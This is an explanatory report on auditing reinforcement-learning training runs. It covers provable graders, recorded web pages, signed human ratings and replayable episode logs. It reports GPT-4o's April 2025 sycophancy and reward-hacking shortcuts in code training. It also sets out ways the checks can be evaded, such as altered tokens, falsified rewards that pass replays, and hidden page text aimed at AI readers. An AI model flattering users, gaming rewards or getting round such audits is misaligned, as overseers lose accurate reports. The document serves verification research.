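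Solberg reports that FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. But by default each proof checks only one output token, so the GPU takes about 9.3 seconds per grade, even if the grade is a single digit.

Checking one token is enough if the grader replies only with "9". If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning first, the proof shows that the model would give a 9 after that reasoning, but not that the model wrote the reasoning, so someone could have inserted a paragraph praising the answer. An optional setting checks every token of the reply without measurable slowdown, according to Ticong, but by a looser standard that allows tokens other than the model's first choice. FlashProve also accepts shortened replies, so if a grader's "10" takes two tokens, the provider could cut it to "1" and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs prevent this by including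 the stopping rule.

The grader also has to generate its replies with the integer version of its model. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from the ordinary floating-point model with the integer version's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. A company that served the ordinary model could therefore often fail to prove an honest score. The difference in quality can be small. Solberg's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 81.8% of a general-knowledge test correctly, against 83.2% for the original, but it chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. As with the fixed-point reward model, the developer should use the provable version from the first update and test that version for bias.

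### The cost of 100,000 proofs

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is about 750 English words or one short web page, and most browsing transcripts are longer. Sable was tested at up to 16,384 tokens on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Multiplying the published figures for one proof by 100,000 gives the following.

| System | Tokens per grade | GPU-hours | Size of proofs | Checking, on one processor core or thread |
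|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 1,024 | 260 | 1.9 TB | 24 days |
| Sable | 4,096 | 2,570 | 14 TB | 22 days |
| Sable | 16,384 | 11,040 | 36 TB | 47 days |

At the rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses, the Sable proofs would cost about $6,400 or $28,000, and FlashProve's would cost about $650. Based on FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, reading the same text without proofs would take under four GPU-hours. The verifier could split the checking among many cores. Running 24 checks in parallel is far better than using 24 threads on a single FlashProve proof, which saves only four seconds.

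These sums are modest for a training run of this size, but neither system suits the example run as it stands. FlashProve's limit would force the developer to cut each episode down to its final answer and a few lines of evidence. The program that chooses those lines would affect the reward, so a verifier would have to examine it too. Sable accepts longer transcripts, but its proofs reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and the example run needs five times as many, so a company with a secret grader would refuse. Even with an open model, Sable ran out of GPU memory on a 32,000-token sequence.

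Other systems may close the gap. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports figures that the company Attestable published for a 31-billion-parameter model, including 53 tokens per second on a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens, with proofs under 8 MiB that take less than a second to check. At that speed, 100,000 grades of that length would take about 8,600 GPU-hours. Attestable describes the results as alpha, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company has not published its code, so outsiders can't confirm them. Infobae also cites the earlier system VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the model that FlashProve uses, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

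As with the reward model's scores, proving only a random sample of 3,000 would reduce the compute needed, provided the grading company commits to every score before the verifier picks the sample. This would take about eight GPU-hours with FlashProve, and about 330 with Sable at its longest tested length. It would also keep the total well below Solberg's 20,000 proofs, provided the company gave other customers few enough proofs.

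If the grader is an open model, a verifier may not need a proof. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview of a research workshop, describes another approach, recomputation, in which an independent party runs the computation again. Song notes that this works only if the verifier has the weights, the full input and the random seed. For the example run, a developer could therefore choose an outside company that hosts an open model, and the verifier could recompute 3,000 grades on its own machines. Small floating-point differences would change some scores, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many mismatches to accept.

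### Proofs for unmodified serving

FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to avoid the integer model. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and records intermediate results. Afterwards it proves a random selection of the computation's steps, with a tolerance for normal rounding. A provider that runs a cheaper model gets most of these steps wrong and will almost certainly fail the check.

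Checking a selection leaves a gap that matters more for a grader than for a chatbot. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. In a grader's 50-token reply, only one token may carry the score, and the provider could replace just that one. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, but changing one token would still pass because it is only 2% of the reply. Song treats small edits after an otherwise honest computation as out of scope. A grader could close the gap by replying with only the score, since a single changed token would then be the whole reply.

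The prototype is also far from ready for production models. Song's main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

### Recording web pages and replaying them

Live pages also cause a problem that no proof of inference addresses. Suppose the price of the hotel room rises from €94 to €120 after four of the eight attempts, and the grader's reference answer is €94. The first four attempts then earn 1 and the last four earn 0, although the policy searched equally well every time. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so training reinforces the first four only because they ran before the price changed.

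Developers can avoid this by recording the site. A proxy server between the policy and the internet saves each request and its response, and answers later visits from the saved copies. All eight attempts then get the same price, and the manifest can include a hash of the whole recording, as with any frozen sandbox.

A recording only contains responses to requests that someone has already made. If a person recorded a search for refundable rooms on 12 June, sorted by price, the proxy has only those pages. A policy that opens the second page of results, adds a filter or checks 13 June makes a request with no saved response. Even an identical click may fail, because many sites put a session code or the current time in each request. A recording also can't reproduce how a site that keeps track of a basket or a login changes its later pages according to what the visitor did earlier.

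These gaps add up over an episode. If the recording covers each step with probability 0.9, it covers all of a 20-step episode only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Coverage probably also falls as training leads the policy to take actions that the person who made the recording did not.

The developer must then decide what happens when a page is missing. If the proxy returns an error and the episode earns 0, training penalises the policy for leaving the recorded routes, even when its own route was better. If the program discards the episode, the policy learns only from the recorded routes. If the proxy returns the most similar saved page, the policy may see prices for the wrong date, and the matching rule becomes part of the objective. Fetching the missing page from the live site lets the episode continue but reintroduces changing prices. The developer should include the choice in the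 manifest.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 websites, has this limit. It scores each step an agent takes against what a person did, so an agent that took another valid route would lose points. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead provides working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The copies can respond to any action, but they are frozen and separate from the live web.

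Recordings work much better for auditing than for training, because an auditor only needs to see what the policy saw and doesn't need it to do anything new. For the example run, the attested program that opens the connections can save every page and log its hash. The auditor can read the saved pages or give them to the grader again. At 20 pages per episode and 100 KB per page, the recording would take about 200 GB before compression.

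### TRACE and the record of tool calls

A browsing episode also involves tools that the developer runs itself, such as the browser and the form-filling program. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for recording what an agent ran. Infosecurity Magazine describes a TRACE record as a hardware-backed document that links the machine's environment, the software, the policies in force, the data's classification and the tools the agent used.

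The format mostly combines existing standards. It uses a standard token for the claims, the Internet Engineering Task Force's roles of attester, verifier and relying party, and a draft standard for entering signed statements in a public log. It also uses AMD's memory encryption to stop the cloud operator from reading the data. In the example run, the record for the hotel search could show that an approved browser ran under a rule allowing certain sites, and a verifier could read it without knowing how the developer's cluster works. The developer would still want to add a hash of each page and each grade, because a record of the tools and policies doesn't show what the site returned.

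TRACE comes from OPAQUE and has support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, all of which sell confidential-computing products or services. The Linux Foundation now governs the specification, which should limit any one vendor's control over it. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks, but the number of users is unclear because automated systems often download the same library many times.

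In 2026, agents reached outside systems from environments that their developers thought were closed, so a network rule in a settings file doesn't prove which connections an agent made. OPAQUE makes the same argument for TRACE, and the argument is sound even if the company benefits from it. A TRACE record that lists only the rule wouldn't prove which connections were made either. The measured program that opens connections for the policy should therefore log every attempt, including the ones it refuses, and the sandbox should have no other route to the network. Someone also has to test that no other route exists, because the program's log wouldn't show traffic that bypassed it.

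### Authentic pages and wrong answers

The hotel search can pass all these checks and still earn the wrong reward. For example, the booking site may advertise €94 and add a €30 charge at the last step. The site did send that page, the grading company did send the score, and a proof could confirm that the agreed model produced the score. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' output from the guarantee, and Ticong treats accuracy as separate from the model's identity.

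Site owners can also exploit this. A hotel could use white text on a white background to tell AI systems that its page offers the cheapest refundable room available. If the policy and the grader both read the saved page, both may treat the claim as true. A proof of inference would then certify that the grader read that text and gave a 9. Over many updates, training could make the policy favor pages with such text, because those episodes receive higher rewards.

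Authentic evidence establishes who answered and what they sent, but someone still has to check whether the answer was right. A reviewer could do this for a sample of 300 tasks by looking up each price by hand and going as far as the payment page. The check would have to happen within minutes of the episode, before the price changes.

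## Recording the judgments of human raters

In the example run, human raters score 50,000 episodes directly. They also compare pairs of answers to train the reward model, both before the run and before each retraining. The reward model scores another 150,000 episodes, so human judgments help set the reward for a fifth of the run. A program can keep a signed record of every judgment, although it can't hash a rater as it hashes a weights file.

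### One signed judgment

Suppose a rater gives 7 out of 10 to an answer about tenancy law. The record of that judgment should hold the following.

| Item | What it lets a verifier check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the rater's key | The holder of a registered key gave this answer | Whether the holder judged the answer without help |
| Times of display and reply | The judgment came before the update that used it | What the rater did in between |
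| Hash of the instructions | Every rater had the same text | Spoken training, bonuses, messages from managers |
| Hash of the screen | Wording, layout, order of the answers | Whether the rater's own computer displayed it properly |
| Episode hash and the answer, "7" | Nobody moved the score to another episode | Whether the rater would say 7 again tomorrow |
| Assignment number | No judgment is missing | Why a rater dropped out |
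| Hash of the merging rule | The reward follows from the signed answers | Whether the rule is sensible |

An audit firm or staffing agency should check who the raters are and register their keys. A developer that did this itself could invent 500 raters and sign for all of them. The log needs only a pseudonym for each key.

Measured code should draw the raters at random and log each assignment before anyone sees the episode. Otherwise the developer could keep convening new panels until one gave the result it wanted. If raters overall are evenly split on an answer, half of all three-person panels will favour it, so a developer free to discard panels would need two attempts on average to get a favourable one.

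The software that turns a click into a signed record also needs outside review, because raters rarely notice when it records the wrong choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They noticed in 9% of those trials. A dishonest rating program could probably record the opposite of each click without being caught, even if it showed raters what it had recorded. Asking raters to confirm their log entries months later would be an even weaker check.

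A record can also include how the rater read the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow raters as they moved between a prompt and two responses. Raters re-read a response in about half of the trials. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement among raters, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement. A verifier could use such data to find raters who never scrolled to the second response. Slow reading wouldn't prove that a rater took care, though, and a script can fake mouse movements.

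### Merging and discarding answers

The rule for merging raters' scores can change which answer training favours, even when every signature is genuine. Suppose three raters give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 2, and answer B scores of 7, 7 and 7. Training favours B if the rule takes the average (6.7 against 7), but A if it takes the median (9 against 7). A developer that chose the rule after seeing the scores could choose the winner, so the rule has to be in the manifest before the first judgment.

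Honest mistakes in this step can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was found by manual inspection months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Rules for discarding raters matter as much, because developers have good reason to discard many. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models read the word "they", had to discard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers for inattention or poor work, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. But the choice of whom to discard changes the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts,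 because those raters tended to find prompts less harmful than the others did. It is not yet known whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

A developer could drop raters who dislike its products and claim it did so for quality control. The log should therefore keep the discarded judgments, so that a verifier can recompute the rewards with and without them.

### How often raters agree

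A complete log proves what raters answered, but how informative those answers are about the episodes depends on whether other raters, or the same raters on another day, would have answered the same way.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, compared each of four raters with the other three and found agreement of about 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of task. On emotional conversations the figure can be lower. The three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026) chose the same response 57.6% of the time on average, when tossing coins would give about 50%. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

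κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the three pairs of raters in *AttuneBench*, it was 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23.

Disagreement can reflect taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. The researchers reviewed samples by hand and attributed most of the disagreements to factors such as length, formatting or an ambiguous request, and few to mistakes. A reward model loses most of this information. The ones in the study were almost as decisive about pairs that divided the raters as about pairs on which everyone agreed.

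Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some answers express no preference. In one dataset, a rater gave the same exchange ("Hello" followed by an ordinary greeting) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but when one person rated two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about 20% of the time.

Repeat ratings help separate taste from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 58.6% where they had first called one response only slightly better. As a simple model, suppose that a rater picks their settled favourite with probability 0.8 each time. The two sittings then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under this model, two different people with the same tastes would also agree only 68% of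 the time. Agreement of 60% to 74% between raters could therefore reflect large differences in taste or very small ones. Ten people are too few to tell which, and noise probably accounts for more of the disagreement than reading the answers by hand would suggest.

Raters also use number scales differently. When experts rated images from 1 to 5 in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. If the raters at those two extremes each score four of the eight attempts at a question, and all eight are equally good, the generous rater's attempts get an advantage of about +0.68 and the strict rater's about −0.68. One person should score all eight, or the merging rule should first adjust for each rater's habits. A verifier can check this from the log if it records who scored each attempt.

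### Changed instructions

The instructions are the easiest part of human rating to review because they are short and anyone can read them. A line such as "prefer answers that mention our cloud service" would stand out. But smaller changes to the task also change the labels, by amounts that nobody could predict from reading.

The clearest experiment on how task layout affects raters' judgments is now dated, with data from late 2022. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of the same task, marking tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The tweets and definitions were identical, and only the number and order of the screens differed. The share marked as hate speech ranged from 26.8%, when both questions were on one screen, to 33.5%, when raters checked all their tweets for hate speech before checking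 them for offensive language.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Rewording the question alone changed their stated preferences in some settings but not all. In *RubricBench* (2026), the same people judged pairs of answers with a human-written rubric and a model-written one, and their accuracy fell to 61.0% with the model's rubric. The wording of the item matters too. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version of it 0.

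The record therefore needs a hash of the whole screen as well as of the instructions. The hashes show that something changed between update 200 and update 201, but not how much the change affected raters' answers. To measure that, the developer can randomly assign raters to the old and new versions for a few days and log both sets of answers.

### Raters who ask a language model

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot, copy its verdict and sign it, and the record will show nothing wrong. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free text, 44 had seen responses that they took to be a model's. This doesn't measure how many workers use models. For that, the paper cites a 2023 estimate, now old, that 30–40% used them to produce text, and a 2025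 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

All of these figures concern written answers. Clicking "A" takes less effort, so raters may have less reason to use a chatbot for it, but they are also less likely to get caught if they do. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and suspicious speed to detect chatbot use, and a click gives them no writing style to check. Some had disabled copy and paste, which a rater can get around with a phone camera. If raters used chatbots for a third of the 50,000 directly scored episodes, models missing from the developer's inventory would have set about 16,700 rewards. If many raters used the developer's own chatbot, any bias it has toward the developer's products would feed back into training as human judgment.

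Help from a language model can improve labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) re-labelled a set of comparisons that people had already verified. People working with a language model matched the verified labels on 87% of objective questions and 77% of subjective ones, better than people working alone. A developer using this method should still disclose it and list the model as a grader. If the developer claims that people scored the episodes unaided, the strongest evidence is supervised work in a room without other devices, which costs more and narrows the pool of raters.

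### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary users can be raters too, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows what can happen when their clicks become a reward. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

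The GPT‑4o update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the primary reward. OpenAI adds that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback.

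This can happen even if no click is false. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.6 from the primary reward and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has weight w, the totals are 0.6 + 0.5w and 0.5 + 0.8w, so the flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds one third.

If OpenAI had kept a complete signed log and shown it to a verifier before the release, the verifier would have seen that OpenAI had added a reward source, how much weight it carried, and that nobody had edited the clicks. With the conversations attached, the verifier could also have compared the thumbs-up rates of replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them, which might well have exposed the problem. But someone would have had to think of that comparison. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

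The log would not have shown how people fared a week after a flattering conversation, or what the majority who left no rating thought of it. More clicks don't help with either. A million clicks fix the thumbs-up rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but that rate still measures only whether people pressed the button. The log also would not have shown how far the policy would move towards flattery once training rewarded it.

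The evidence might not have changed the decision either. OpenAI set aside its expert testers' doubts because the offline evaluations and the user trial had gone well, and it later said this was the wrong choice.

The log would have been more useful afterwards, because OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment without published figures. If the log had recorded each reward term for each episode, an outsider could have recomputed the advantages without the feedback term and counted how many changed sign. The count would have shown what the term did in this run, though not what the model would have become without it.

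### Hidden items

A verifier can test raters by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. For *HPSv3* (2025), an image-preference dataset, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and new raters had to match their labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone clicking at random would pass this test 0.6% of the time. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs would fail it 37% of the time, so a strict threshold also removes competent people with slightly different taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly.

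Test questions with known answers catch raters who don't read them. They are less useful against raters who ask a language model, since a model will get most easy questions right and contested questions have no known answer.

Other hidden items test for bias. The verifier writes two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they recommend the developer's product or a comparable rival's. Unbiased raters should choose each about half the time. The verifier should also repeat some ordinary items to measure how consistent each rater is. It has to commit to a hash of the list of all these items at the start of the run and keep the list secret from the developer until the run ends. Measured code has to keep the items out of the policy updates.

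### A second panel

The most informative check is to have an independent panel re-rate a random sample, which the verifier should draw after the developer has committed to the log. For the directly scored episodes, the verifier can show the panel two attempts at the same question, ask which is better, and compare the answer with the logged scores.

Disagreement on individual pairs is normal, so the verifier should look for a tilt. Suppose it collects pairs in which exactly one answer recommends the developer's product. The developer's raters prefer that answer 55% of the time, and the true rate for the independent panel is 50%. The number of pairs needed to detect a difference d is roughly

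n = (1.96·√q + 0.84·√(q − d²))² / d²

where q is the share of pairs on which the two panels choose differently. This assumes one judgment per pair from each panel, no ties, independent judgments, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. With d = 0.05 and q = 0.35, which is in line with the agreement in *HREF*, n is about 1,100. The panels would then disagree on about 385 pairs, split roughly 220 to 165, where unbiased raters would split them almost evenly. If the panels judge different pairs, the verifier needs about 1,560 judgments from each.

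Judgments by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater judges m pairs, and the correlation between one rater's judgments is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.02, the sample would have to about double if 22 raters judged 50 pairs each, but grow by only 8% if 220 raters judged five each. The cost is small either way. The raters in *HREF* took about three minutes per judgment and earned $16 an hour, so 1,100 judgments would take 55 hours and cost $880 in wages.

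Finding enough relevant pairs may be harder. If the policy attempts each question eight times, the 50,000 episodes come from 6,250 questions. If 2% of those questions concern something the developer sells, the verifier has 125 to work with. One pair from each would reveal a difference of about 15 points but not one of 5 points. The comparisons used to train the reward model could supply more pairs.

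A verifier should not accept the reward model's test accuracy in place of re-rating those comparisons. When Wu randomly swapped the labels on 10% of training pairs, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swaps did more damage on close pairs, and reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. Tampering also looks most like ordinary disagreement on those pairs. A random sample of 1,100 pairs would contain about 330 of them.

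If the independent panel's judgments differ from those of the developer's raters, the cause could be the people or the instructions on their screens. The verifier can separate these causes by giving half of the independent panel the developer's screens and the other half neutral ones. If the half using the developer's screens still differs from the developer's raters, the difference comes from who the raters are or how their managers treat them. Any difference between the two halves comes from the screens. Each half needs a full sample, so the number of pairs rises from 1,100 to 2,200.

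Two panels of raters may agree because both are wrong in the same way. Raters on both panels could be getting their judgments from the same chatbot, and a second panel of ordinary users might have liked the flattering GPT-4o as much as the first did. If a run uses feedback from ordinary users, the second panel should include people with the expertise to judge the answers, and its members should be asked directly about flattery.

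## Tying episodes and rewards to the weight updates

Signed judgments, attested graders and frozen tests help establish what reward an episode received, but the training program might still have used an altered copy of that reward. To rule this out, the developer needs an episode log, a tamper-evident record that links each of the 500 updates to the weights before it, the episodes and rewards used in it, and the weights after it.

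### The contents and size of the log

Each episode's entry needs to record the episode's tokens, which ones the policy wrote, and the probability the policy gave each of those. It also needs the episode's group, its reward, and the test output, signed score or signed judgment behind that reward. The entry must include the hash of the weights that produced the episode, because an asynchronous trainer may use episodes from a policy several updates old.

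After update i, measured code combines the hashes of the 2,000 entries into one hash eᵢ, as it does for the rubrics. It then extends the log:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ wᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ ‖ eᵢ ‖ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ₋₁ and wᵢ are hashes of the model's state before and after the update, and cᵢ is a hash of the settings. The state includes the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training program uses to size each step. Each record starts with the state hash that ended the previous one, so if the developer made an undeclared update between two records, those hashes wouldn't match. If the developer sends Lᵢ to the verifier after every update, it can't rewrite the log later.

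The settings belong in every record because they can change during a run. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the sampling temperature, the group size, the limit on each step and the use of the verifier during training. Its three presets make one, two or three verifier calls, so the amount of checking behind a reward can also vary.

At 10,000 tokens per episode, the example run produces 10 billion tokens. Each token ID takes four bytes, because many vocabularies have more than 65,536 entries, the most that two bytes can distinguish. The table again assumes a policy with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each and an optimizer that keeps two four-byte numbers per parameter. It also assumes about 1 KB of other data per episode.

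| Part of the log | Size for the example run |
|---|---|
| Token numbers | 40 GB |
| Token probabilities | Up to 40 GB |
| Rewards, sources, signatures and hashes | About 1 GB |
| Weights after every update | 200 TB |
| Optimizer state after every update | 800 TB |

The episodes and rewards would fit on one disk, but the model's states would not, and hashing those states is slow. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) measured 687 milliseconds to hash 1 GB on a small virtual machine. At that speed, hashing all the token numbers would take under half a minute, but hashing the 2 TB of weights and optimizer state would take 23 minutes after each update unless many machines shared the work.

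### A signed chain with random replays

The signed chain of training records that Liu and Sharma built avoids hashing and storing complete states. Their system handles each update as follows.

1. The program records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. It runs the update and records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these records together with the previous record and a nonce, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
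4. If the number is 0.01 or less, it runs the declared update again from the old state. It compares the weights' fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key from a hash of the old one.

The trainer must commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it, so it can't cheat only on unchecked updates. Someone who steals a signing key can't derive earlier keys from it and forge old records.

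The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each row of a weight matrix by a fixed projection matrix with fewer columns, then hashing the product. For example, if a row has three weights and the projection matrix has a single column of equal entries, the product is proportional to the row's sum. Changing one weight changes the sum, so an attacker has to alter at least two to hide a change, perhaps adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from another. With l columns, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

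The projection therefore forces a cheater to change more weights, which makes a random check of one weight more likely to hit a changed one. The proven guarantee is still weak against small changes to the weights alone. If a row has 4,096 weights and the projection keeps 41 numbers, an attacker could hide a change in 42 weights. Checking one weight picked at random from 2 billion would then hit the change about once in 48 million tries.

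The experiments are more reassuring than this bound. Liu and Sharma optimised the weights of a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour on chosen texts without changing the fingerprint, and the system detected every attempt they plotted. In a separate test, the changes that escaped detection barely affected the model's output. Nobody has yet shown these results for a model the size of the example run's policy.

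The system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and used at most 1.11 times the memory for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, with 1% of updates replayed. Part of the saving comes from copying the optimizer state out of the GPU during the forward pass. The program also recovers the old weights when needed by subtracting the update from the new ones.

The signing key has to sit on the developer's own machine. Other designs would protect it with a trusted execution environment, but Liu and Sharma put it in a program obfuscated to make it hard to read or modify. They had no professional security audit. They gave an AI agent running Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a valid record of a model trained on undeclared data, and it failed. That seems adequate for the research leaderboard they built, but a large laboratory with a commercial reason to cheat could try for much longer.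 For the example run, the signing program should run in a trusted execution environment, and the verifier should repeat some replays on machines that the developer doesn't control.

### False rewards pass every replay

Liu and Sharma claim that their method works for any closed update function. In other words, the new weights θ and optimizer state s must depend only on the old ones and the batch d:

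(θᵢ, sᵢ) = f(θᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁, dᵢ)

To enforce this, their system extracts the compiled GPU program, which has no hidden inputs. It also measures the program's size, because a program large enough to contain a dataset would defeat the purpose of logging the data.

A reinforcement-learning update meets this definition if the batch includes the rewards. The program can then compute every advantage and the gradient from the tokens, groups, old probabilities, settings and rewards alone. But the rewards came from R(x, e, τ), and whatever produced them is not part of f.

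In the first section's example of four attempts at a programming task, an operator could change the second reward from 0 to 1 before the program assembles the batch, and the log would record the 1. A replay would then compute the same skewed advantages as the training program and arrive at exactly the weights in the log. The verifier could replay all 500 updates and find nothing wrong, because the skewed update still follows from its batch.

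Liu and Sharma's leaderboard has the same gap for test scores. It can attest an evaluation's inputs and outputs, even when the evaluation needs an environment, but it doesn't verify the scoring.

The developer can shrink the gap by making more of the reward path repeatable. A frozen reward model's score depends only on the model's weights and the episode, so a replay could recompute it for 150,000 episodes. The verifier can rerun the hidden tests on saved solutions for another 400,000 episodes and regrade the 300,000 answers that the in-cluster grader scored. The log can hold only signed replies for the remaining 150,000 rewards, which came from an outside grader or from people.

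### Which rewards to recheck

A verifier that can't recompute every reward should consider how much each one changed the policy. In a group of eight attempts, a single pass has an advantage of +0.875, but if seven attempts pass, each has only +0.125. A false pass therefore does the most damage when every other attempt in the group failed, and a false failure does the most when every other attempt passed, because its advantage is then −0.875.

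*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests a similar rule during training. It rechecks some passing attempts with a stronger test and lowers the rewards of those that passed without solving the task. On LeetCode problems, training started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the attempts were such shortcuts. Prioritizing the groups with the fewest passes suppressed the shortcuts with half the rechecks.

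Choosing the groups with the fewest passes was better than choosing at random only when a caught shortcut earned less than an ordinary failure. If every pass in a group was a shortcut, giving those passes the failing reward makes all eight rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

A verifier checking a finished log can use the rule for finding honest mistakes. But a dishonest developer who knew the rule would put false rewards in groups with several passes, where each has less effect but more would go unnoticed. The verifier should therefore choose part of the sample at random.

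### How many updates to replay

Replays are still necessary to show that the developer used the logged batches at all. Suppose 5 of the 500 updates don't follow from their batches. If the verifier checks each update with probability p, it finds at least one bad update with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵

At p = 0.01, this is about 4.9%. To reach 95%, the verifier has to check about 45% of the updates, or 225 of them.

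| Bad updates out of 500 | Chance of finding one at 1% | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, a 1% check found undeclared data almost every time at levels likely to matter. But they spread the data evenly across the run, so many updates contained it. A reinforcement-learning run may have only a few hundred updates, each built from thousands of episodes. Five updates of the example run contain 10,000 episodes, which is enough to introduce a bias towards the developer's products.

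A developer might also restart the run until the random checks miss every bad update. Liu and Sharma argue that with 1% checks this would take about 100 full training runs on average. That is true only if around 460 of the 500 updates are bad. If only five are bad, the checks miss all of them on the first run 95% of the time.

Replaying 45% of the updates adds only 9% to the run's computing if updates take a fifth of it, because a replay doesn't regenerate or rescore any episodes. Storage is harder, because a replay needs the state from just before the update. The developer could keep only every tenth state, which would reduce storage from 1,000 TB to about 100 TB, and the verifier would then replay ten updates at a time. But if the five bad updates all fell within one stretch of ten, the verifier would have to check 95% of the stretches.

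It is better for the verifier to choose during the run which updates to replay. Once the developer has sent Lᵢ, the verifier decides at random whether to replay that update, so the developer needs to keep only the last few states. The developer may not want to hand over its weights, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust. Sending a 2 TB state there over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes.

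Some checks that take less compute can cover every update. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) limits retraining to a few suspicious stretches of training, and finds candidates partly by plotting how far the weights moved between checkpoints. In the example run, an update that moved the weights ten times as far as its neighbours would stand out. A developer could evade this check by keeping its bad updates to an ordinary size.

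### Attesting every input and every step

The run-time registers in a trusted execution environment record only what the measured program reports, so a compromised program could leave inputs out. *EXIA*, a 2026 framework by Huang, Kao and colleagues, moves the recording to a more privileged layer of software inside the protected machine. That layer receives each input and hashes it into a chain before passing it to the application, so a compromised application can't skip an input or rewrite the chain.

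The verifier computes the expected value by running the same inputs through the same chain, so it needs all of them. This works well for training on public data. Huang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.47% when training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a public text. In the example run, nobody knows the inputs beforehand because the policy hasn't generated its episodes yet.

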